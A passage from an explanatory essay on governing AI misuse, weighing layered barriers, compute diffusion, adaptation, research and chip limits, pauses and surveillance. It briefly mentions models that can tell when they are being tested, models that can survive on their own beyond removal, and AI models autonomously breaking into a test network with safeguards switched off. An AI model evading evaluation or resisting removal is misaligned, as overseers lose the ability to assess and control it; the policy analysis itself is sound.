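An attacker with an unwatched machine still has to obtain a dangerous model, turn its output into a plan and carry the plan out. The fifth premise, that nothing else will stop the attacker, holds only if every barrier to these steps fails. Each layer of partial measures is an imperfect barrier that stops some of the attempts that get past the others. Their combined effect depends on how much each one stops and on whether the same attempts get past all of them.

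### Barriers that do not require watching every machine

| Barrier | How it helps | Premise it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding dangerous models | People who cannot train such a model have nothing to run | Small hardware will suffice |
| Monitoring large clusters and cloud services | Inspectors can stop forbidden training and large-scale use | Small hardware will suffice |
| Controlling physical materials | Suppliers refuse to sell DNA or equipment | Nothing else will stop them |
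| Detecting preparations | Police, colleagues or suppliers notice a plot in time | Nothing else will stop them |
| Deterrence | Fewer people try | Someone will attempt it |
| Defenses that limit damage | Vaccines, backups and isolated networks keep an attack small | One use can be catastrophic |

The table leaves out the premise that attackers can find an unwatched machine, because coverage is the measure that weakens it.

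Withholding models and monitoring clusters both work because a small machine can usually run a dangerous model only after somebody with a large cluster has trained it. But Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only 10^20 FLOP to train. Sixteen H100s could do that in under two hours. If a specialized model of that size could help someone design a pathogen, no limit on large clusters would prevent someone from training it. They therefore also suggest controls on laboratory equipment and DNA orders, which would still work after the knowledge had spread.

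Deterrence works by changing what people expect to happen to them. Bostrom holds that for sufficiently destructive technologies, deterrence would be inadequate "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught". Members of the apocalyptic residual have already accepted consequences as severe as any court could impose. If one successful attack is enough to cause catastrophe, deterrence has to dissuade every one of them.

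Penalties can still deter most of the people outside the apocalyptic residual who might cause a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 92,000 people would run a forbidden AI project out of ambition or curiosity and 8,000 belong to the residual. Penalties that dissuaded 99% of the first group and none of the second would leave 8,920 people, a cut of 91%. Harsher penalties would then achieve very little, because about nine in ten of those remaining would not care about being punished.

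Bostrom sees more promise in screening people while a technology is still hard to use. For the first few years, perhaps only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory could misuse it, so checking applicants for jobs there more closely could noticeably reduce the risk. That would give governments time to prepare other measures before everyone else could use the technology.

### Independent layers and shared faults

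Suppose an attempt has to get past four barriers, and each stops 80% of the attempts that reach it. The share that gets through is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%

That is one attempt in 625, from four barriers that would each look rather poor alone. But the multiplication is valid only if getting past one barrier makes an attempt no more likely to get past the next. Suppose that in 5% of cases some shared fault defeats all four at once. Then the share is:

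0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0016 ≈ 0.052, or 5.2%

The fault lets through 32 times as many attempts. Adding a fifth barrier with the same fault would lower the share of attempts that get through only to 5.0%, whereas adding one that the fault didn't affect would lower it to 1.0%. Planners should therefore look for barriers that fail for different reasons before they try to increase the number of barriers.

Barriers may share a fault. For example, several DNA suppliers may use the same screening software, or an attacker may work in a laboratory that already has the materials and the permits. Differences in attackers' skill can have a similar effect. Suppose half of all attackers are amateurs, whom each barrier stops 98% of the time, and half are experts, whom each barrier stops 62% of the time. The average is still 80%, but about 1% of attempts now get past all four barriers instead of 0.16%, and nearly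 all of them come from experts.

An AI model that could design a pathogen might also help its user evade suppliers' screening, the police and vaccines. Barriers that fail independently against people with ordinary abilities may therefore fail together against people with such a model. Estimates of how well each barrier works today are a poor guide to how well they would work together against those people.

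The risk also depends on whether a shared fault helps a few attackers or all of them. In the example from the leakage calculation, 8,000 attackers would be expected to succeed 80 times over a century without coverage. If four layers let through 5.2% of these successes, because one attacker in twenty could get past every layer, about four would remain, and the risk of at least one over the century would be 98%. If there were instead a 5% chance that the layers failed against everybody for the whole century, and a 95% chance that they worked as intended, the average share getting through would be the same, but the risk would be only 16%.

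Testing each barrier separately will not reveal a fault they share, so testers would have to send mock attackers through the whole chain, which takes many more trials. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.16% of attempts get through, they would need about 1,900 attempts with no successes. The mock attackers would also have to be as capable as the real ones.

### Trading layers against coverage

In the same example, each attacker could try 100 machines and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success on an unwatched one. To keep the risk over a century near 1%, no more than one machine in 800,000 could go unwatched. Extra layers reduce the chance of success, and the tolerable share of unwatched machines rises by the same factor. If they cut the chance a hundredfold, to one in a million, one machine in 8,000 could go unwatched.

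A ten-thousandfold cut removes the need for coverage, because it lowers the expected number of successes over the century from 80 to 0.008. The risk is then 0.8% even if nobody monitors any machine. The next table shows how many extra barriers this cut would take if each stopped 80% of attempts.

| Extra layers | Attempts that get through | Tolerable leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 in 800,000 |
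| One | 20% | 1 in 160,000 |
| Two | 4% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Three | 0.8% | 1 in 6,300 |
| Four | 0.16% | 1 in 1,200 |
| Four, with a shared fault in 5% of attempts | 5.2% | 1 in 41,000 |
| Six | 0.0064% | No coverage needed |

Coverage can also be measured by the share of attackers it stops. Because these attackers can each try 100 machines, watching 99% of machines stops only 37% of attackers. To stop 80%, as one ordinary layer does, a government would have to watch about 99.8% of machines. A government that starts with no protection would do better to build a few mediocre barriers than to begin registering home computers.

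Relying on layers alone is risky, however, when as many as 80 successes would be expected without them. If there is more than a 1% chance that the layers fail against everyone, the risk over the century exceeds 1% no matter how many layers there are. Few governments could honestly claim 99% confidence in barriers that nobody has tested against a far more capable AI. Adding moderate coverage would not solve this problem, because if the layers fail, the tolerable leakage is again one machine in 800,000.

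For a cumulative danger, one layer may be enough. In the earlier example, a catastrophe took 100 successful attempts and the world could expect 300. Stopping 80% of attempts would reduce the expected number of successes to 60, which would practically rule out a catastrophe.

### The lead of large developers

Several of these barriers take years to build, so it matters how long a dangerous capability stays with a few large developers. Pilz and colleagues offer a simple model of that delay:

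performance = A(H(money spent))

H converts money into operations, and A converts operations into an AI model's performance. H improves as chips get cheaper, and A improves as researchers find better algorithms.

These improvements have an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance each year, which helps large developers as well as small ones.

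Suppose a dangerous capability appears once performance passes a certain level. The developer with the most money reaches that level first. Later a mid-sized company can afford to reach it, and eventually an individual can. By then the richest developer has a much better model, which it may be able to use for defense.

If everyone has the same algorithms and chip prices, and budgets stay fixed, the delay in years is log(ratio of the budgets) ÷ log(yearly improvement). For example, a large developer might spend $1 billion on training, while an individual can spend $10,000. If algorithms improve tenfold each year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation each year, the individual can match the developer's original training run after about 4.3 years. If algorithms improve only threefold each year, it takes about 7.7 years.

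In practice, large developers have raised their budgets much faster than others and keep many of their algorithms secret, which lengthens the delay. Publishing a model can remove most of that delay. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026, and anyone who stole a closed model's weights could eliminate the gap immediately.

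Large developers' lead can also shrink when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now adds little accuracy. If a dangerous capability has a similar ceiling, small developers will eventually match the best performance anyone has achieved. Large developers could still run far more copies of their models, but Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not help where attack is inherently easier than defense. For example, even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a poison that a weaker one designed.

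The lead also does not protect anyone from a model that its own developer cannot control. Leading developers might recognize the danger and decline to build such a model, but the access effect would keep increasing the number of people who could build one. The authors conclude that overseeing large developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". If AI lets individuals do enormous harm, they think that both this oversight and defensive measures may be inadequate, and that governments may need powers to restrict the research itself.

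### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the delay before a capability spreads, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner accepts that AI may make massively harmful attacks much easier, that terrorists will attempt them, and that a single one could be catastrophic. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely prevent such AI from spreading.

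A government can follow the most advanced AI by concentrating on the largest clusters, because the best model always takes a great deal of computation. It is harder to keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, away from terrorists, because that capability takes less computation every year. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up scrutinizing anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

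Toner would use the time to help power companies and other essential services improve their security, to build the newest AI into defensive software before attackers have anything similar, and to plan for recovery. The suggestions for pandemics include broad-spectrum vaccines and antivirals, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines the general idea as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. In the attacker model, the same number of people have access, but their chance of success or the damage from each success is lower.

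Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open models, a kind of limited restriction that Toner favors. They can also lengthen it by forecasting a capability before it appears, so that preparations start sooner.

How much an extra year of buffer helps depends on the other layers. Suppose a defense takes five years to build and the buffer lasts one, so the world is exposed for four. With 0.8 expected successes a year, as in the attacker example without coverage, the four-year risk is 96%, and another year of buffer would reduce it only to 91%. If other barriers had already cut the chance of success a hundredfold, the risk would be about 3%, and the extra year would reduce it by a quarter.

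Scher and colleagues argue that adaptation, the way societies manage most dangerous technologies, would not be enough for AI. They suggest that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out but infeasible to defend against. In other fields, such as computer security, defenders might eventually win, but only after a period when AI can attack systems that nobody has yet strengthened. Superintelligent AI might also invent new kinds of weapon. They consider it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

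That last claim depends on how many new technologies AI would lead to and how likely each is to be indefensible, and nobody knows either number. If AI led to 20 new technologies and each independently had a 10% chance of being indefensible, the chance of at least one would be 88%, but it would be 18% if each had a 1% chance. An indefensible attack would also support near-total coverage only if somebody could carry it out with a small machine. An attack that required a superintelligence in a large data center would be a reason to monitor large data centers, which Scher and colleagues propose.

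There may also be no buffer. Bostrom imagines a leading laboratory publishing a paper and a popular blogger explaining a week later how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. Society might then have only hours or days to react. The lead of large AI developers makes this less likely for capabilities that first appear in their own models, since they can test for those capabilities before release. That lead offers no protection when somebody discovers a new way to use a model that is already public.

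Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reply to both points in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. On the biological example, they point out that besides information, an attacker needs materials, specialized equipment and practical know-how. Governments can act on all three now, and doing so would also help against attacks that involve no AI. On computer security, they observe that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download these tools, but they mainly helped defenders, who had better access to the systems under test. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites.

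They also argue that restricting AI is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training much cheaper could defeat the restrictions, and the damage would be worse in a society that had prepared no other defenses. This is another example of the shared-fault problem, which also counts against near-total coverage if a government relies on it as the only barrier.

Kapoor and Narayanan make the stronger argument about today's dangers. Their reply is weaker about future ones, because know-how and equipment would stop being barriers if AI and automated laboratories supplied them. Toner concedes that adaptation might fail if AI advanced very fast and several new threats arrived within a few years. Toner also excludes the danger of losing control of AI systems smarter than people. That danger is the main reason Scher and colleagues want a halt, so the two sides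 are partly discussing different problems.

Adaptation is also politically harder than restricting AI companies, as Kapoor and Narayanan explain. A president can restrict a few companies by order, but strengthening schools, hospitals and power grids requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US government has a poor record at this. An estimate of what layers achieve should therefore use the barriers that governments are likely to build, which may be much weaker than the ones experts recommend.

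### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on practical know-how comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Language models already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, but those tests could not show whether a beginner would succeed at the bench. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or were short. This study randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without AI models from mid-2025. Its analysis plan was fixed before the researchers learned who had received the help, and independent judges assessed the results. The AI made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

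So in 2025 the physical steps were still a real barrier for beginners, even with a model that could answer their questions. That is evidence against the fifth premise for the models of that time. But the lack of a statistically significant difference does not rule out a useful amount of help. Suppose five of 75 people succeed without AI and ten of 75 succeed with it. The success rate would be twice as high with AI, but a standard statistical test would not count the difference as significant.

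The trial is even less informative about the small probabilities that matter for a weakest-link danger. A trial of 153 people cannot distinguish a 1 in 10,000 chance of success from a 1 in 1,000,000 chance, although the tolerable leakage is a hundred times higher in the second case. The trial also tested novices rather than trained attackers with money and several years to practice.

The trial's only lesson about far more capable AI is that good scores on written tests may not carry over to the laboratory. A later model might watch through a camera and correct each mistake as it happened, or direct laboratory robots. Researchers could learn whether the barrier is weakening by repeating the trial with each new generation of models. Toner values such experiments because they give early warning and so lengthen the buffer.

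### Cyberattacks in 2026

Computer security has provided a real-world test of adaptation. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five countries including the US and the UK, warned that AI could transform cyberattacks within months. Software makers then issued fixes at record rates, and as late as September 22, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that no comparable rise in attacks had followed. But by November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), so about three months had passed between a clear warning and widespread misuse.

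Organizations in several sectors were reporting incidents. Artex, the automated hacking tool then getting the most attention, was reportedly used in an October break-in at the European Commission. Martin notes an FBI warning that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

But the NCSC also said that standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their activity was easy for defenders to notice. The agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

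Attacks can still succeed because a defense protects only the organizations that adopt it. If good practice stops 95% of attacks but only half of all organizations follow it, it stops at most 48% of attacks spread evenly across them. Attackers who can choose their targets will succeed more often, just as they do when they can look for an unwatched machine. The NCSC's finding also covers only detected attacks, so it probably overstates how well good practice works against the most skillful attacks.

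A week later there was stronger evidence about more capable AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds test networks for models to attack. In April 2026 one model had become the first to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Zero Energy, a newer test, has stronger security, and its designers planted no route in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions.

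The same day, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a title far less reassuring than its statement the week before. The two are compatible, since most attackers in November did not have an unrestricted model of that quality. But the test suggests that stronger-than-usual security will not keep such a model out. If open models again follow about four months behind, organizations may have only until early 2027 to prepare for attackers who have one. The test did not measure whether a network defended by an equally capable AI could resist an attack, or how much damage an intruder could do before people responded.

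For now, defenders may be unable to match such a model with their own AI. An NCSC official cited by Martin expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. More capable AI could write and test repairs by itself, but those repairs would protect only the organizations that installed them.

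## Whether dangerous capability can be kept off small machines

Near-total coverage and layered measures are ways to cope once small hardware can run or train a dangerous AI. Governments could instead try to prevent this by limiting research that makes AI more efficient, limiting improvements in chips, or requiring chips to run only approved code.

### What slower progress would buy

In the earlier invented example, the computation needed to train a dangerous capability had to fall 10,000-fold before 16 H100s could do it in a week, which took 8.4 years at a threefold yearly improvement. If restrictions cut the pace to 1.5 times a year, it takes about 23 years:

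log(10,000) ÷ log(1.5) ≈ 22.7

Better chips shorten the wait, because a small group cares about the price of the whole training run. If algorithms improve threefold in a year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation, the price falls by a factor of 4.5. The next table shows how many years the price would take to fall 10,000-fold.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Computation per dollar grows 1.5 times a year | Computation per dollar stays the same |
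|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| 1.5 times | 11.4 | 22.7 |
| 1.1 times | 18.4 | 97 |

Stopping chip improvement alone adds little more than two years, and slowing algorithmic improvement to 1.5 times a year adds about five. Doing both adds more than 16. To keep dangerous capability off small machines for a century, governments would have to stop chip improvement and keep algorithms from improving by more than about 10% a year.

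These measures delay only training, since people with small machines could run a dangerous model as soon as it was released. The measures therefore work only if nobody trains such a model, or if whoever does keeps others from obtaining it.

### Limiting research

Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable and research that would help people evade inspectors, such as better methods for distributed training. They would exempt narrow applications like self-driving cars. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments check that others are complying, from rewards for whistleblowers to AI systems that screen a company's code.

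The main difficulty is that useful experiments can be small. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined the innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had made about half of them using fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total, which eight H100s can perform in a day and a half. A limit of 16 chips outside monitored facilities would not prevent such work, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Barnett concludes that only very tight limits on computation would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and recommends combining them with other measures, such as laws.

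But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so somebody eventually has to test them on more chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important inventions help far more at large scale, and they infer that restricting large-scale computing could substantially slow both the discovery and the use of new methods. Inspectors could catch these tests by reviewing the code of every training run on a monitored cluster. A secret laboratory might invent a method on a few hidden chips, but it would risk exposure if it tried the method on a large cluster. It could still use the method on its own chips or publish it for others with small machines.

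A ban would also deter people from working on AI. Scher guesses that total effort on advancing AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. How much this would slow progress depends on how much each additional researcher contributes. If the pace is proportional to effort, cutting effort to 10% reduces yearly improvement from threefold to about 12%, and the 10,000-fold fall takes 84 years. If the pace depends on the square root of effort, because many researchers duplicate each other's work, algorithms still improve about 1.4-fold a year and the fall takes 27 years. So even a ban that some researchers evade could slow yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, provided that people do most of the research.

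That condition may not last. The threat of prison doesn't deter an AI system, and a covert project whose AI can do research no longer has to recruit scarce experts who might reveal it. It needs only chips and a copy of the model. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect, and therefore considers secret data centers the hardest problem. One suggested remedy is to stop developers from training AI that is good at AI research, for instance by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data, but leading companies are racing to build such AI.

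### Limiting better chips

Chip progress is easier to police because it depends on a few companies with enormous factories. Scher suggests that makers of chip-design software, such as Synopsys and Cadence, could refuse to serve forbidden projects. Inspectors could also study new designs or take finished chips apart to check that performance was not rising. Building a rival to the leading chip factories in secret would be far harder than hiding an experiment in a basement.

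In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, the 2023 essay behind the police-state argument, Matthew Barnett doubted that limits on hardware would cause much delay. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if a ban made hardware about ten times as expensive, he argued, progress could bring the price back down within a decade. This is a good objection to a ban that only raises prices, but it does not apply to one that stops manufacturers from making better chips, because prices would then fall more slowly or stop falling.

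Consumer hardware could become a problem if there were enough of it. *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. A related post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), argues that a government could not secretly cheat by linking up ordinary computers, because it would need 5% to 10% of all the computers in the world. If production of consumer hardware were on track to roughly double, Plan A's fallback would be to cap production with tradable permits, to redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, or to cap only the chips that had not been redesigned.

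A cap on production makes sense against a state that needs a vast number of machines, but it achieves almost nothing against an attacker who needs only one. Redesigned chips might help more, but graphics and AI both consist largely of matrix arithmetic, so a chip that could not do the arithmetic for AI would be useless for games. Manufacturers could more realistically make consumer chips slow at AI by leaving out specialized circuits. If that made training ten times as expensive, algorithms that became three times as efficient each year would offset the increase in about two years. At 1.5 times a year, they would take about six.

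### Chips that run only approved code

The third lever relies on digital signatures. A regulator or manufacturer approves a program and signs it with a secret key. The chip checks the signature before running the program, and won't run anything unsigned or altered. If every AI chip worked this way, a smuggled one would be of little use for forbidden training.

To prevent dangerous inference as well, the chip would have to check the model. Scher compares a blocklist, which forbids particular models, with an allowlist, which permits only approved ones. An allowlist looks safer because nobody can reliably determine everything a model can do. But regulators would still need grounds for approving a model. Developers can filter its training data, train it to refuse certain requests or test it for dangerous skills, but none of these methods is robust yet. The nearest precedent is digital rights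 management, which is meant to stop people from copying films and music, and Scher notes its poor record.

This third lever makes near-total coverage unnecessary only as long as dangerous AI requires specialized chips, because governments can then leave ordinary computers alone. Once ordinary computers are enough, the rule has to cover those too. The lever then amounts to near-total coverage, with all the trouble that old machines and unfixable flaws would cause.

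### How intrusive a halt would have to be

In 2026, people who fear superintelligent AI disagreed about how far these measures would have to go. On the more pessimistic view, a superintelligence could probably, in principle, be trained on a laptop. Banning AI data centers or powerful GPUs might delay superintelligence by years or even decades, while restricting freedom about as much as nuclear safeguards do. Preventing it for centuries would require far more drastic measures.

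The more hopeful side replied that laptops won't become dangerous unless people keep improving chips and algorithms, and that governments can stop those improvements. If consumer machines seemed likely to become dangerous in a few decades, governments could use that time to develop chips that block dangerous programs while protecting privacy. Ending large-scale investment would prevent most of the improvements. The authorities would also visit any researcher who was about to publish a way to halve the cost of training, as they would visit somebody designing a cheaper bomb, but they wouldn't have to search people's homes.

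The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. The IAEA mainly checks materials and facilities, while national secrecy laws restrict weapons research but leave much related science unrestricted. Physicists have studied how lasers might enrich uranium since the 1970s, and they can still publish basic laser research that might one day make enrichment cheap. No radically cheap method has been found, but nobody has shown that one is impossible. If one were found, governments could still guard the uranium, whereas AI would have no rare ingredient to guard once ordinary chips were enough.

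Hardly anyone wants to improve nuclear weapons as a hobby, but many people would want to keep improving AI, and some would sincerely believe they were helping humanity. Social stigma could shrink that group, as it has for other kinds of research. The hopeful side agrees that its plan depends on the stigma lasting.

The two sides disagree most about how much cheap theoretical work could achieve. If a few people thinking hard could supply the missing ideas, a ban on industrial research would end investment and public demonstrations, but the crucial work would continue and the danger might become harder to see. If progress needs large experiments, the same ban could remain effective for a long time. The evidence on today's methods favors the need for large experiments, at least for the inventions that matter most at scale, but it can't settle what a completely different approach to AI would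 need.

They also disagreed about what counts as intrusive. Defenders of a rule that AI chips costing more than $1,000 may run only signed code said it would change few people's lives, since most phones and game consoles already work that way. Critics answered that no law requires those restrictions, and that anyone who dislikes them can buy an unrestricted computer. People would keep that choice under a rule limited to expensive AI chips, but not under one covering all computers.

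But the optimists' time scale is hard to defend. Some of their arguments depend on laptops taking more than a century to become dangerous. In the example above, that happens only if chips stop improving and algorithms improve very slowly. If governments fail to secure either condition, laptops become dangerous in a decade or two.

### Permanent and temporary pauses

Matthew Barnett's case for expecting a police state rests partly on a comparison with tax havens. Governments have repeatedly tried to get rid of tax havens, but they survive because each one profits from refusing to cooperate. A country that developed advanced AI during a worldwide pause could gain far more, so he thinks enforcing the pause in every country would probably require a world government. Because small experiments and published insights produce much of the progress in algorithms, that government would have to suppress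 what most people regard as free speech.

One reply is that a temporary pause can still be useful. Researchers could use the time to make AI safer, and governments could lift restrictions on the kinds of system that experts came to trust. Another reply is that people would rather abandon a pause than live under a global police state, so the pause would more likely collapse. This makes tyranny less of a worry, but it does not help anyone who was counting on the pause to keep the first premise false.

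Matthew Barnett was less sure about the merits of a brief pause, though he warned that one might be hard to end. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which became part of a plan to close every reactor. An AI pause could also last longer than intended if governments demanded proof of safety that no developer could supply.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for limited restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Delay could mean more deaths, because safe superintelligence might prevent many. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least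 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives future generations. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay would easily meet that threshold, since researchers would solve the easiest safety problems first.

Rival countries might even have reason to cooperate. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Racing makes sense if the rival is racing, but if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, which could easily outweigh the advantage of winning. An agreement could therefore be stable if each side could see that the other was keeping to it.

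If algorithms improve almost threefold each year, Carlsmith calculates, a secret project with 10% of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. A ban on research would slow the project down, while AI systems that do research could speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a broad coalition controlling chips could probably maintain a pause for a few years, and perhaps considerably longer, but that a pause lasting decades might fail. Becoming highly confident that nobody was doing secret research would require a surveillance apparatus that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary".

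Ending the pause safely is also a problem. Before a country could resume development, an international body would have to judge whether the country's next AI was safe, and its inspectors might need to see the country's most valuable methods. If an inspector passed those methods to a rival, they could speed up the hidden projects that the pause was meant to outlast.

A few years of restraint would change the coverage argument only if the limits on hardware kept tightening. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to shrink to less than a tenth of one H100 after five years. If they improved 1.5 times a year, it would have to shrink to about two H100s, still well above an ordinary home computer. A temporary pause can therefore postpone the need for near-total coverage, and the outcome then depends on whether people used the time to make AI safer and prepare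 defenses.

### What governments could not undo

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett lists 15 developments that could cause governments to lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | People defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; threats of enforcement lose credibility |
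| Difficult | Existing chips become too hard to track; new chips become too hard to track; distributed training improves; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes |
| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; new paradigms or longer-running models need less training; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases a model that can survive on its own |

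Governments can seize chips and renegotiate treaties, but they can't make researchers forget an idea. Scher observes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. A failed research ban is therefore worse than its rating indicates, because a government could tighten the ban again but could not take back what people had discovered in the meantime.

A model's public release is almost impossible to undo because thousands of people may have copied the file. If the developer had shared it with only a few people, the authorities might stop it from spreading, but they would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy. Even complete training records might not prove that a developer had deleted an unreleased model, because someone could have reconstructed the weights from the physical signals that chips give off as they run, and the developer would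 be in the best position to do so. An autonomous model could be even harder to remove. Barnett cites a RAND report on desperate measures, such as shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere, but doubts that even these would be enough, since some data centers have shielding.

The ratings are one researcher's judgment and do not measure how likely each development is. They suggest that waiting for clear evidence is riskier than it looks, because governments can lift an unnecessary restriction but cannot recall a released model. The case is strongest for the more modest preparations that Barnett recommends, such as tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated. Whether to ban research now also depends on how much good the research would do.

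### How a failing restraint would show itself

If governments froze both computation and research, AI models should stop getting better. Scher therefore suggests testing new models for improvements that their developers can't explain. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the code running on monitored clusters. Some rule-breakers might reveal themselves by publishing their results or holding meetings, and a secret state project might attract notice if well-known researchers disappeared from public life.

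Each of these signs can mislead. Researchers cannot predict exactly how capable a model should be from its training computation and data, and some models can tell when they are being tested. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a model can also become more dangerous without new training if people let it reason for longer. An unexplained improvement is a reason to investigate but proves nothing by itself. Inspectors also cannot test a model they don't know exists.

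Steady progress would give governments time to react. If the computation needed fell threefold every year, Scher and colleagues expect plenty of signs that an agreement was becoming unstable. A breakthrough as large as the transformer, which by one estimate cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, might come without warning. Such a jump equals about two years of progress when efficiency improves threefold a year, almost five years at 1.5 times a year, and 21 years at 1.1 times. The more governments slow ordinary progress, the more their remaining time depends on whether someone makes a breakthrough.

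Scher and colleagues also worry about alternatives to deep learning, the method behind today's AI, because these would probably need far less computation. *Foom & Doom 1* describes an extreme case, often discussed a decade or two ago, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Tests would reveal little until shortly before the system reached superintelligence, and the team would not need a cluster large enough for inspectors to notice. Nobody has shown that such a shortcut exists, but controls on chips and large experiments can't rule it out.

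Governments could prepare for unexpected improvements in algorithms by setting stricter limits than current algorithms require. To allow for one more improvement as large as the transformer, they would have to cut a limit of 16 H100s to about two. A hundredfold improvement would require a limit of about a sixth of an H100, which would cover good gaming computers.

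## How to weigh near-total coverage against its own dangers

If all five premises were true, only near-total coverage could prevent the catastrophe, but it would not follow that governments should build a system to provide it. They would still have to weigh the dangers of the system itself. A system that could stop nearly every forbidden use of a computer would give enormous power to whoever ran it, and they might use it to do something as bad as the catastrophe.

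### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom imagines such a system in a scenario called the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads video and sound, which AI software interprets in real time. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station," where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors check on the officers.

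The authorities would not have to break encryption, because the cameras could record what people typed and what appeared on their screens. But a camera around someone's neck can't show what an AI does after the wearer leaves the room. The system would probably also need monitoring inside the computers to guard against AI dangers.

The scenario's often-quoted low cost is hypothetical. Bostrom calculates that if watching one person came to cost about $140 a year, watching everyone would take less than 1% of world output, or about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. He thinks the system would plausibly save money overall by preventing ordinary crime, but the cost figure does not include any harm from misuse.

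"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments, though critics sometimes treat the Panopticon as Bostrom's plan. It calls the danger a *pro tanto* reason for surveillance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that technology will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely under the present world order.

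Bostrom also mentions the cruder measure of locking up anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

### Tyranny and single points of failure

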